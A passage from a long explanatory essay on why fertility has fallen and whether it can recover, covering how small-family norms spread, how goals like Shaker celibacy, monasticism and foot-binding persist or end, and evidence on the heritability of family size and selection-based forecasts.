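These findings make the simple mismatch theory less plausible. Many women have to put up with discomfort or worry for years to limit births, so they need a fairly strong reason to do it. The number of children a woman has is also an unreliable guide to how many she wants, since some women who want no more children stop using contraception and become pregnant. But the findings do not show how often a desire for a baby overrides a plan to have no more, because researchers count women who stop using contraception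 only if they still don't want to be pregnant. Some of those who fear infertility presumably hope to have children later.

### How small families began, spread and lasted

Colleran suggests dividing the decline into three stages (the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility) because each may have different causes. This division helps to reconcile the evidence.

Copying cannot explain the first small families because nobody had small families to copy. Most models of copying assume that people of high status already have fewer children. A change in what parents could gain better explains how small families began. When more children survive and skilled work pays well, it makes sense to spend more on each child, and people who postpone having children have an advantage in competing for good jobs. In *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests an earlier route, in which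 rich parents with few heirs could do more for the status of each, so families at the top tended to be small and others copied them. He thinks this fits past centuries better, and that the competition for careers fits the present.

The investment explanation is weaker for the poor. An unskilled worker's children gained less from having few siblings than a professional's did, at least in Sweden, yet the poor now have small families too. According to the abstract of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), most of the recent fall in fertility has been outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. In 2025, Thailand's fertility rate was 0.87 and Colombia's was 1.01. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if people learned the norm from better educated neighbours, as the Polish women seem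 to have done. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick don't think that changing norms, or any other commonly proposed cause, can explain all of it.

Once small families are normal, other factors may keep them that way. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. They also point out that couples can't have a fraction of a child. A slight rise in the cost of housing can therefore lead a couple who were undecided about a second child to stop at one. If half the women in a generation have one child fewer, the generation's average falls by 0.5, for example from 1.8 to 1.3. Contraception probably matters more at this stage than at the start, because it makes a small family much easier to achieve. In one model that Colleran describes, low fertility lasts only while new ways of living that go with small families keep appearing.

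### Whether the wish for few children defeats a drive

The wish for a small family would override an evolved drive only if people felt a strong pull towards having more children and resisted it. There is little sign of this. UNFPA, the United Nations' reproductive health agency, surveyed people in 14 countries with more than a third of the world's population (*The real fertility crisis*, 2025). Most of the 14,000 respondents thought two or three children ideal, according to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*. Someone who wants two children and has two has not had to overcome a desire for more. Some people may long for a baby but decide against it on principle. They could be cases of override, but they are unlikely to account for much of a worldwide decline in fertility.

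Recruitment explains more. Parents who stop at two children so that both children can go to university act out of love for them and a desire for the family to do well. Both motives are very old, but people learn from others that a degree is the way to satisfy them. The Polish study suggests that people may also learn what a normal family looks like, and the wish to fit in with friends is an evolved motive too.

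Recruitment explains how the goal of a small family won, but the decline is also an environmental mismatch because that goal came to reduce fitness. Limiting family size for the sake of the family's status probably helped parents leave more descendants when poor children often died or could not marry, but in twentieth-century Sweden it left them with fewer. The mismatch is mainly in how people trade children against status, and only partly in how contraception affects the desire for sex. A mismatch theory that left out learning could not easily explain why fertility in neighbouring Polish villages, with much the same economy and the same contraceptives, differed by more than one child per woman.

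It is harder to say whether people endorse having so few children. Nearly one in five people in UNFPA's survey expected to have fewer than they would like, or none. In India, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025*, 38% gave lack of money as a reason for having fewer than they had wanted, and 22% gave housing. These people may endorse an ideal of two or three children but not endorse having only one. Learned ideals can account for much of the fall from five children to two, but a fertility rate of 1.0 or 0.8 is lower than most people's ideal, so postponement, expense and the lack of a suitable partner must explain much of the rest. Expense is not fully separate from learned ideals, because people also learn from others what a child needs. Parents with much less money often have more children and do not think each child needs a bedroom.

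Most people who want a small family and have one probably endorse that wish. They can give reasons that would still hold if they knew where the wish came from, such as their health, their work and the time they can give each child. But the surveys asked people only what they wanted, not whether they would still want it after learning how much their neighbours' example had influenced them. A Polish farmer's wife with two children might be surprised to hear that she would probably have had three or four in a less educated village a few miles away. If she thought it over and was still glad to have two, her wish would be an endorsed value, even though she got it partly from her friends.

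## How long culturally transmitted goals last

A woman who is glad to have two children may stay glad for the rest of her life and still raise daughters who want four. Her goal lasts her lifetime but does not pass to the next generation. Conversely, a monastery can survive for centuries even if half its novices leave within a year, as long as enough new ones arrive.

Learned values can last a lifetime. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College in Vermont, who mostly came from well-off conservative families. Many became more liberal there under the influence of teachers and the most admired students. When Newcomb interviewed them again about 25 years later, most had kept their new politics. He thought it helped that they had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. But keeping liberal opinions did not require these women to resist hunger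 or lust, so lifelong celibacy is a harder test of whether learned values last.

### A rule for growth and decline

Whether a goal lasts across generations depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that the women in a group have *b* children each, that a share *f* of those children keep the group's goal as adults, and that the group gains *c* converts per member in each generation. In each generation the group's size is multiplied by

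(*b*/2)*f* + *c*.

The rule halves *b* because each child has two parents, and it assumes that members marry each other and that their children survive. The group keeps its size if the result is 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. This is only an illustration, since rates in real groups vary more.

In a celibate order *b* is 0, so *c* must be at least 1, meaning every member must be replaced from outside. In a group whose women have 1.4 children each, 80% of whom keep the goal, the first part of the rule is 0.7 times 0.8, or 0.56, so the group needs at least 0.44 converts per member. Without converts, 1,000 members would shrink to 560 after one generation, 314 after two and 176 after three. Even if every child kept the goal, the group would lose 30% of its members each generation. A group whose women have four children each can lose half the children and still keep its size without converts.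 The Amish are well above that threshold.

### The Shakers

Ann Lee, the founder of the Shakers, taught that sexual relations were the root of evil in the world. She sailed from England to New York in 1774 with eight followers, and in the following century the sect grew to about 5,000 members. Religious Ecologies' *Communistic Societies*, a copy of part of the 1926 American census of religious bodies, reports that the Shakers' main period of missionary work ended in 1835 and that their numbers fell steadily after 1860. It lists 1,728 members in 1890, 516 in 1906, 367 in 1916 and 192 in 1926. At the average rate of decline over those 36 years, a group of 100 Shakers would have shrunk to about 16 in a generation of 30 years.

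For a long time the Shakers made up for the lack of births by taking in orphans and unwanted children, who could decide at 21 whether to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*. After the villages stopped serving as orphanages, the only new members were converts, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory* notes. By 1926 only 15 of the 192 Shakers were under 13. One of the last two communities, at Canterbury in New Hampshire, eventually stopped admitting outsiders.

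Short-term Shakers probably outnumbered lasting ones, according to Stein (1997), who used the villages' journals in *The "Not-So-Faithful" Believers* to track who joined and left. Some came for food and a bed for the winter. One man took his two boys and left because he disliked haymaking in the late afternoon. Another, Ruben Treadway, left, confessed to the lies he had told about the Shakers, came back, left again, and was begging for readmission within two months. Stein also cites the economic historian John Murray, who found that by the middle of the nineteenth century literate members were more likely to leave than illiterate ones. The literate members may have had better prospects elsewhere.

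These departures matter to the growth rule because a convert who leaves in spring does not replace anyone. The last village, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, had the same problem. According to Busted Halo's *The Last of the Shakers*, it gained 18 recruits in roughly three decades and most of them left, although about two people a week were still asking about joining.

A few people did keep the goal for life. Arnold Hadd joined in 1978, when he was 21, and was still a Shaker in 2026. Deseret News' *The Last Shakers* reports that he has called his celibate life a "wonderful privilege" and at times a "dreary, horrible existence". He seems to know what he gave up and to approve of the choice, so he is a fairly good example of an endorsed value overriding a drive for nearly fifty years, although other motives, such as companionship and faith, may have helped. June Carpenter is a weaker example because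 she joined at about 51, when she was already too old to have children. She died in November 2026, leaving Hadd, one novice and a sister who had joined the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026).

The Shakers had no children and had to recruit every member, yet they lasted two and a half centuries in America. They never gave up celibacy, but eventually too few people were willing to adopt it.

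### Monks and their families

Buddhist and Christian monasteries have kept replacing their members for well over a thousand years. Unlike the Shakers, they belong to religions in which most people marry. A lay family can admire celibacy, send one son to a monastery and raise several other children who admire it too. The monasteries therefore need lay families to pass on the willingness to give a son, and these families do have children.

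Families may also gain from a son's celibacy. Among Amdo Tibetan herders and farmers in western China, many households have sent a son to a monastery, typically between the ages of seven and ten. Monks make up about 15% of the local men, according to *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*. A monk does not inherit, so his brothers have more animals and land to share. His celibacy leaves the family with fewer descendants unless they have enough extra children to make up for the ones he never has.

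In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) concluded that monks' celibacy helps their relatives reproduce. They surveyed 530 households in 21 villages, with 268 living monks. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and men with a monk for a son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. Women who married a monk's brother had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women.

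In the researchers' mathematical model, much more celibacy evolves if parents decide whether a boy becomes a monk than if the boy decides. By Hamilton's rule, a boy benefits genetically from celibacy only if he gains about two extra nephews or nieces for each child he gives up. His father is equally related to all his grandchildren, so the father benefits if the monk's brother gains even slightly more children than the monk loses. Boys enter monasteries at seven to ten, so their parents usually make the decision or strongly influence it.

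Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, made two serious objections. The first is that a monk's brother can have more children while the family still ends up with fewer grandchildren. If two sons would each have had two children, the family would have had four grandchildren. If one son becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times as many children as he otherwise would, the family has 3.5. The second objection is that the comparison of grandfathers included men with one son or none, who were very unlikely to have a monk in the family whatever they wanted.

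Micheletti, Ge and colleagues replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023) that younger brothers, who are more likely to become monks, have fewer children anyway. Among men who had a brother and were not monks themselves, the first-born averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45, so a family gives up fewer grandchildren by sending a younger son to the monastery. Among first-born men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not. On these figures, two lay sons produce 1.53 grandchildren, and one first-born lay son with a monk for a brother produces about 1.72. But some of the men in the survey were in their teens or twenties, so part of the gap between first-born and younger brothers may be children the younger brothers had not had yet.

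At the critics' request, the researchers repeated the comparison of grandfathers using only the 236 men with at least two sons. Those with a monk son had an estimated 14% more grandchildren, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14% fewer to 51% more. Micheletti and colleagues take this as a strong sign that having a monk son at least does not reduce a man's number of grandchildren. The interval is too wide to be strong evidence of that, because it includes a 10% loss as well as a 25% gain.

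So nobody has shown that a monk's family gains in fitness, though the family probably loses much less than the monk does. Even without a gain in fitness, parents may send a son to a monastery to keep a herd together, earn religious merit or have one fewer child to feed.

Across the world, celibacy tends to occur where such reasons are strong. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies and found celibacy mainly where marriage is monogamous and families inherit wealth, especially land. The evidence is strong for the link with monogamy and moderate for the link with inherited land. However, Buddhist and Christian societies account for most of the pattern, and societies that took celibacy from the same religion are not independent cases. The researchers allowed for this statistically, but two religions are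 still few to generalise from.

The Tibetan villages also show that such a goal can survive an interruption. The Chinese government closed the monasteries in 1958, and for about twenty years parents could not send their sons to them. When the monasteries reopened, the practice quickly recovered. Parents who had grown up with it were still alive, so a sixty-year ban might have had a different result. Families have since begun to give up the practice without a ban, perhaps because sons can now earn a living in nearby towns and compete less for the family's animals.

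### Children's houses on the kibbutz

The kibbutz tried to change how people behave towards their own babies. Jewish settlers began founding these communities in Palestine in the early twentieth century, and members shared property and work. On most kibbutzim, children slept in a children's house with others their age. Nurses looked after them during the day, and a watchwoman did so at night. They saw their parents for a few hours in the late afternoon. The founders wanted to free women for the same work as men and to keep families from competing with the community for people's loyalty.

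The arrangement lasted for decades. Some kibbutzim had moved children back to their parents' homes by the 1960s, and by the end of the 1990s nearly all had.

Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher argued in *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975) that evolved attachment had overridden the founders' ideal. Mothers, including some who had grown up in children's houses, led the demand to have their children at home. The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who had studied a kibbutz in the 1950s and expected culture to override evolved drives, came to a similar view. Sleeping in children's houses does seem to have been hard on some babies. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that 48% of the infants who slept there were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of kibbutz infants who slept at home. Each group had only about two dozen infants.

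Other researchers give more weight to work and money. The first settlers lived in tents and huts, and the children's house was often the safest building they had. Later, kibbutzim could afford flats with extra bedrooms. Work was also still divided by sex. Men did most of the farming, while women ended up in the kitchen, the laundry and the nursery, so a mother spent her days looking after other people's children and still gave up evenings with her own. A debt crisis in the 1980s weakened the kibbutzim generally, and many later gave up equal pay as well.

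The crisis cannot have started the change, because many children had gone home before it. Prosperity explains the timing better, since it let parents have what they wanted, but it doesn't explain why they wanted children's bedrooms more than a better dining hall. Attachment easily explains that preference but not the timing, because the founders presumably loved their babies too. The founders' ideal probably held the drive back while people were poor and committed to it. Their children and grandchildren probably felt the same pull towards their babies, but were less committed to the ideal and had more room. They kept the day nurseries, which suggests that they objected to children sleeping away from home rather than to communal care as such.

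### Communes and costly rules

The founders of a commune are usually committed to it, since they gave up something to start it. It is harder to keep members who might prefer to let others do the work. According to one theory, demanding rules help because someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up meat, alcohol, jewellery and letters from home. Members who obey the rules therefore show the others that they mean to stay.

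*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compares 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. Among secular communes, which generally broke up sooner, the number of demands made no clear difference. Sacrifice alone therefore doesn't seem to bind people together. A member who thinks God requires a rule has a reason to keep it however well the commune is doing, whereas a member of a secular commune can keep reconsidering whether the rule is worth the trouble.

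The study cannot rule out other explanations. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add rules and leaves more records where historians can find them. Religious communes may also have recruited better.

Costly behaviour may also help by persuading the next generation. Joseph Henrich argues in *The evolution of costly displays* that learners look for actions that a person would be unlikely to perform without believing what he says. A child learns more from seeing his father go hungry than from hearing him praise fasting. In terms of the growth rule, a demanding group may keep more of its children but attract fewer converts. The Shakers could not benefit from keeping more of their children, because they demanded celibacy and so had none of their own.

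### Attitudes that outlast their causes

Some attitudes seem to have long outlasted the circumstances that produced them. The economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough changed what people thought women should do. Someone with a hoe can farm without unusual strength and stop to mind a child, but controlling a plough and the animals pulling it takes strength. Men therefore did the ploughing, and people came to think of the home as the place for women.

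Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, found that where people's ancestors used the plough, fewer women now have paid jobs and more people think men have a better claim to jobs when jobs are scarce. To separate inherited attitudes from local conditions, they looked at the children of immigrants, who share the same laws and labour market. Daughters of immigrants from plough-using societies were less likely to work than other immigrants' daughters. Few of these women can have had any reason to care who was strong enough to plough, so they had probably learned the attitude at home.

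*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) links medieval attacks on Jews in German towns to antisemitism in the same towns nearly six centuries later. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in those towns as in towns that had Jewish communities during the plague but did not attack them. The towns with medieval attacks also gave the Nazi party more votes in 1928. Many of them had no Jews for centuries in between, so if the hatred was continuous, Christians must have passed it from one generation to the next with few Jews present. The link was weak or missing in towns that had a tradition of long-distance trade or had grown quickly, as one would expect if newcomers and outside contacts interfere with what parents teach.

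Studies like these share a statistical weakness. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred towns in five regions may provide little more information than five towns. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, replaced the historical causes in 27 published studies with random maps on which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the random maps often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did.

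This is a good reason to distrust any single result of this kind, especially one with high statistical significance, but it does not affect all of them equally. Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns that were close to each other, so regional differences are less likely to explain their result. The comparison of immigrants' daughters rules out differences in where they live now as an explanation, but their parents came from countries that may have differed in many ways besides their use of the plough.

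If these attitudes really did persist, we still need to explain why others did not. Nunn's *History as evolution* starts from Rogers's model, in which copying the previous generation is more useful the less often the environment changes. People whose ancestors lived in a stable climate should therefore value tradition more. Giuliano and Nunn tested this with records of ancient climates and found that such people said tradition was more important to them. Their customs had also changed less, even among the descendants of immigrants to the United States, who no longer lived in that climate. Kelly's warning applies here too, because neighbouring peoples had similar climates.

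### The end of foot-binding

Foot-binding in China lasted for most of a thousand years and then ended within a generation. Mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and bound them there, which caused great pain and left many women struggling to walk far. In Ding county, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, families bound the feet of 99% of girls in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none by 1919.

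In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why footbinding lasted so long and then ended suddenly. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. They were right as long as everyone else believed it too, so a mother who spared her daughter the pain risked leaving her unmarried. Every family in a village could have wanted the custom to end and still continued it, because none of them could safely stop alone.

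Families could stop footbinding together. From the 1870s, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Suppose twenty families in a district make this promise. Their daughters can marry one another's sons. Once the group seems large enough, another family can join without hurting its daughter's chances of marriage, and it spares her the pain. Each family that joins makes joining safer for the next, so the change speeds up.

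Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offered a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), after interviewing about 1,800 elderly women. They argued that binding kept young girls sitting still at work that brought in money, such as spinning, and that it ended when factory-made thread and cloth made this work worthless. Other research on rural women found little sign that bound feet had helped them marry into richer families. This counts against Mackie's explanation less than it seems to, because his explanation requires only that natural feet would have spoiled a girl's chances of marrying. Where almost every bride had bound feet, nobody could observe how much they improved her prospects.

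The two explanations are compatible. If a daughter's spinning no longer paid, her parents had less to lose by leaving her feet unbound, and fewer families would have had to promise to stop binding before the rest followed. Mackie's account better explains how quickly footbinding ended, because the value of hand-spinning fell gradually over decades.

Foot-binding shows that a long-lasting goal isn't necessarily deeply held. Parents bound their daughters' feet, despite their reluctance to hurt them, because they loved them and wanted them to marry well. After the marriage market changed, the same love gave them a reason to stop.

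### Why some goals last longer than others

Palmer, Begley and Coe argue in *Saintly Sacrifice* that traditions last when parents pass them to their children and the traditions help those children leave descendants. Their example is the stories of Christian saints, which they think have inspired generations of listeners to help one another. Teaching by parents gives a goal a great advantage, because each generation supplies new holders without anyone having to persuade strangers. But priests and painters spread these stories too, and teaching by parents keeps a goal going only while the parents still have a reason to teach it. Mothers passed foot-binding to their daughters for centuries before the practice collapsed.

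Institutions can supply that reason or make up for its absence, some much better than others. A monastery owns land, trains its recruits from childhood and does not let them vote on celibacy. Kibbutz members, by contrast, ran their own community, so when enough parents wanted their children at home, they could close the communal children's house. A rule that demands sacrifice also protects a goal by driving away the people most likely to change it, but it drives away potential recruits too.

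Culturally transmitted goals probably need the support of an evolved motive more than any of these other influences. Tibetan parents who gave up a son could expect to provide better for his brothers, and Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet because they were concerned for their future. The children's houses worked against parents' attachment to their babies, and needed the founders' unusual conviction to keep going. Some Shakers kept their commitment for life with little such support, but so few people were willing to join them that the group dwindled. This comparison is rough because the cases differ in many other ways and aren't a random sample.

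The wish for a small family has most of these advantages. Parents, schools and employers all encourage it, it serves the desire for status, and it requires no vow. But people who hold it often have fewer than two children each, so to last, it has to keep spreading to the children of larger families. It is also less than a century old in most of the world, so its success so far doesn't guarantee that it will last as long as monasticism has.

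## Whether natural selection can undo the change in values

People who want small families have passed that wish on to many others, but they leave fewer descendants than people who have large families. If children take after their parents in this respect, each generation should include more people who want large families. Some evolutionary researchers therefore expect low birth rates to rise again on their own.

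Natural selection requires that people differ in something that affects how many descendants they leave, and that their children resemble them in it, through genes or teaching. A lasting recovery also requires circumstances to stay much the same for several generations, so that selection keeps favouring the same traits.

Even if selection undoes the change in values, it does so only by changing who is born. It won't make a woman who is glad to be childless regret it. Her outlook may become rarer because she has no daughter to learn it from her, but that wouldn't show that she was wrong. Birth rates could also recover without people wanting children more, because selection favours any heritable trait that leads to more births. That trait could be tenderness towards babies, but it could also be religious faith, impatience or carelessness with contraceptives.

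Selection has little effect on a goal that few people ever take up. Someone who became a Shaker at 20 and stayed left no descendants, but most people who might have joined the sect never met a Shaker. They married, had children and passed on whatever would have drawn them to it. The same goes for most people who would die for a cause. Selection can have a much larger effect on the goal of having a small family, because small families are now normal in most of the world.

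### How fast selection could work

The breeder's equation from the first section, *R* = *h*²*S*, gives a rough forecast. It multiplies heritability, *h*², by the selection differential, *S*, which depends on how much families differ in size.

Suppose 25 women have 40 children, an average of 1.6 each. Six of the women have no children, seven have one, five have two, five have three and two have four. Seven of the children are only children, ten come from families of two, 15 from families of three and eight from families of four. If each mother is counted once for each of her children, the average family size is 2.6, so the selection differential is 2.6 minus 1.6, or one child. Dividing the variance of family size among the 25 women by the mean gives the same answer, since both are 1.6.

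If heritability is 0.2, average fertility rises from 1.6 to 1.8, 2.0 and then 2.2 over three generations, passing the replacement rate of 2.1 after 60 to 90 years. If heritability is only 0.05, reaching the replacement rate takes ten generations, or about 300 years.

The most important assumption here is that nothing else changes how many children people have. If more expensive housing led women to have half a child fewer on average, that would cancel two and a half generations of recovery at the faster rate. The pace also depends on how much families differ in size. If more couples had exactly two children and the variance fell to 0.8, the selection differential would fall to half a child and the recovery would take twice as long.

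The equation also treats each gain as permanent. This is more reasonable for genes than for teaching, because a gene that has become more common stays more common until something changes it. Suppose daughters learn a fixed norm of 1.6 children from schools, friends and films, and each ends up a fifth of the way from that norm to her own mother's number. The average still rises to 1.8 in the first generation, but only to 1.84 and 1.848 in the next two. It can't pass 1.85 unless the norm rises, because every generation ends up most of the way back to the norm.

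### How far children take after their parents

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher found that a woman had, on average, 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. The effect roughly halved with each generation back, as the share of genes in common does, and Fisher estimated the heritability of family size at 0.4. Collins and Page, in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that most later estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

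Estimates of the heritability of number of children vary with the method and the population. According to Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, twin studies that found a genetic effect put heritability at 24 to 43% for women and 24 to 28% for men. One American study found no genetic effect, and neither did studies of some generations of Danes. Researchers can also test whether unrelated people who share more of the common genetic variants have families of more similar size. In Dutch and British data, these variants accounted for 10% of the variation in women's number of children.

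Family size is heritable today, even though genes that reduce the number of descendants should have disappeared long ago, leaving little for people to inherit differently. Before birth rates fell, there seems to have been little heritable difference. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before the decline and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Collins and Page suggest that new conditions gave old genetic differences a new effect. For example, a woman who loved babies and a woman who merely put up with them might both have had seven children in 1800, because neither could easily avoid it, whereas today the first might have three and the second none.

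The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes shows a similar change. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, found that people with more siblings had more children in nearly all of 28 countries. The typical correlation was 0.14, compared with close to zero in most populations before the fertility decline. It rose during the twentieth century but stopped rising in the most recent generation.

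In France, the link between the family sizes of parents and children may be weakening. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) used a survey of about 200,000 people past childbearing age. Among women, the correlation reached 0.19 for those born during the Second World War and fell to 0.15 for those born in the mid-1960s. After adjustment for education, occupation and country of birth, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the 1920s. The unadjusted figures matter more for selection, since the calculation is the same whether daughters of large families have more children because of their genes, their upbringing or their shorter education. Even so, the French figures show that forecasters cannot simply assume the link will persist.

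### The forecast of a recovery

United Nations forecasters assume that once a country's fertility has fallen, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation. They used a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years, and assumed family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The selection differential is then always one child, so fertility in countries that have completed the decline rises by about 0.3 children per generation. *Will evolution undo the demographic transition*, from the Institute for Family Studies, calls it regrettable that they did not use actual family sizes, but says the Poisson distribution fits those sizes fairly well.

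| Children per woman, 2095–2100 | Without heritability | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

If the projection includes the heritability of fertility, the world's population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and would still be growing. Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, also reject the common assumption that the decline is irreversible. They call it "highly suspect" from an evolutionary point of view, because genes partly influence how many children people have and people also respond to changes in their surroundings.

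Birth rates have kept falling since then. The world's fertility rate was 2.25 by 2024, almost as low as Collins and Page projected for the end of the century. Where fertility is very low, selection would take a long time to restore it. South Korea's rate was 0.80 in 2025. If selection raised it by 0.3 children per woman each generation, it would take more than four generations to reach 2.1. By then, without immigration, each new generation would be about a tenth the size of today's.

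### What selection has done so far

If Collins and Page's model is right, selection should already be raising fertility in rich countries. Yet fertility there has mostly fallen for half a century, as Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. It has kept falling even where governments do most to help parents combine work and family. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, reported in 2026 that fertility had fallen unexpectedly steeply in the Nordic countries. Sweden's rate fell from 1.88 children per woman in 1994 to 1.43 in 2024, a period of about one generation. If selection raised the rate by 0.3 in that time, other influences must have lowered it by 0.75.

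Selection can therefore act even while fertility falls. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured its effect in 40 developing countries by estimating how many children women would have had on average if each set of parents had counted equally, however many daughters they raised. The difference between this estimate and the actual average shows how much large families raise fertility by contributing more people to the next generation. The method covers teaching as well as genes because it uses the resemblance between mothers and daughters, whatever its cause.

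In countries with fewer than three children per woman, this effect raised fertility by 4% on average, or about a tenth of a child at a rate of 2.5. When birth rates began to fall, the effect was weaker and sometimes lowered fertility instead. Educated parents at that time still had the largest families and could best afford schooling, and their educated daughters were among the first to have small families. Selection therefore did little to slow the decline at first, but has slowed it more as the decline has continued.

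Genetic studies also show selection and social change working in opposite directions. Among British and Dutch women born in the twentieth century, those with a genetic tendency to have their first child early had more children, so the tendency should be spreading. Yet in most industrial countries, women now have their first child four or five years later than in the 1970s. Mills and Tropf conclude that education, paid work and contraception have influenced fertility trends far more than selection has.

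It is also unclear whether selection keeps favouring the same genes. When researchers pooled data from six countries and several periods, up to 75% of the genetic effects on the number of children could no longer be detected, although the effects on height still could. Apparently, the variants associated with large families partly differ between countries and generations. For instance, a gene that makes people marry young might lead to many births where divorce is rare and fewer where it is common. If selection keeps changing direction, its effects will partly cancel out.

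In *How Long Will Population Fall?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson finds it suspicious that selection should reverse the fall in fertility now, when it failed to do so during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires or in the past few centuries. A coauthor of the 2019 forecast replied that anyone who predicts a long decline has to explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that builds up with every generation. The ancient cases are weak evidence against a recovery, because selection would have had little to act on if family size was barely heritable then. The recent centuries are better evidence, and they suggest that culture can offset selection for a long time.

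### New ways of living

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled how culture might do this. They distinguished the life people would prefer from the life they lead. At the start, everyone has a large family, although 80% would prefer a way of life that goes with a small one but cannot adopt it because they have never seen it. Once a few people begin to live that way, others copy them and fertility drops quickly.

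In the simpler version of the model, children inherit their parents' preferences. The minority who still want large families after seeing the alternative have more children, so high fertility eventually returns. In the more complex version, people can have several preferences and some differ from their parents. Fertility still falls and then rises, but according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?*, it does not return to its old level. Fertility stays low only if new ways of living keep appearing that lead people to have fewer children.

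Suppose university careers reduce family size, and people who aren't drawn to such careers have more children. After a few generations, most people are descended from those people, and fertility rises. Then cheap travel, or something nobody has thought of yet, leads people who were indifferent to universities to have fewer children. Selection has to start again, because resistance to one temptation may not protect against another.

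Collins and Page accept that this could delay or prevent a recovery, for example if robots, artificial intelligence and virtual reality become so attractive that people spend less time together. But they also suggest that people may be getting better adapted to modern life in general. Women in rich countries already work almost as often as men, nearly all children survive, and couples have almost complete control over births. Anything that lowered fertility further would have to affect people whose parents and grandparents had large families despite these conditions.

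The two sides disagree about how alike the temptations are. If one trait, such as a strong love of babies, protects against all of them, selection can build it up steadily. If each temptation exploits a different weakness, culture may always stay ahead, because a new way of life can appear in ten years, while selection takes several generations to respond. The finding that different genes affect fertility in different places and periods supports the second possibility, although those genes could still act through a common trait.

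The model is very simple, with no overlapping generations, resource shortages, governments or mass media. It shows how low fertility could last, but we cannot use it to predict how often new ways of living will appear.

### Children who leave

Arenberg and colleagues argue that fertility could stay below replacement even if nobody invents anything new, because children do not always follow their parents. They divide women into a high-fertility type, who have 1.2 daughters each, and a low-fertility type, who have 0.33. 80% of the daughters of high-fertility women become high-fertility themselves, as do 25% of the daughters of low-fertility women.

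In the long run, this population shrinks by a little over 1% per generation, even though mothers and daughters resemble each other closely and one type has more than enough children to replace itself. Every 1,000 high-fertility women have 1,200 daughters, but only 960 of those daughters keep to large families. Recruits from the other type make up part of the loss. About three-quarters of women eventually belong to the high-fertility type, and every 1,000 women in the population as a whole have about 987 daughters.

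A small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. If 82% of high-fertility women's daughters kept their mothers' way of life instead of 80%, the population would slowly grow. Arenberg and colleagues have therefore refuted the claim that inheritance must restore growth, but their example does not show that decline is more likely than growth. To argue that, they rely on evidence that high-fertility groups are themselves having fewer children.

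Surveys cover 48 mostly developing countries, which contain nearly 45% of the world's people. In all but two, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30. Some of these women may have been starting later, but the same trend appeared at older ages. When Indian women were divided into 16 groups by region, religion, education, and whether they lived in a town or the country, fertility fell in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

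If even the most fertile groups drop below replacement, selection among them cannot stop a decline, because the people who come to make up the population will still have too few children to replace themselves. This is a serious objection to any forecast that treats a group's high fertility as fixed. It is less decisive against forecasts about small groups that try hard to limit outside influence, because we can infer little about them from categories as broad as "religious Americans".

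### Closed religious groups

The Old Order Amish and the Hutterites are Anabaptist farming communities in North America with very large families. Colleran gives them as examples of groups in which a woman learns about family size from neighbours as well as from her mother, but hears much the same from everyone she knows.

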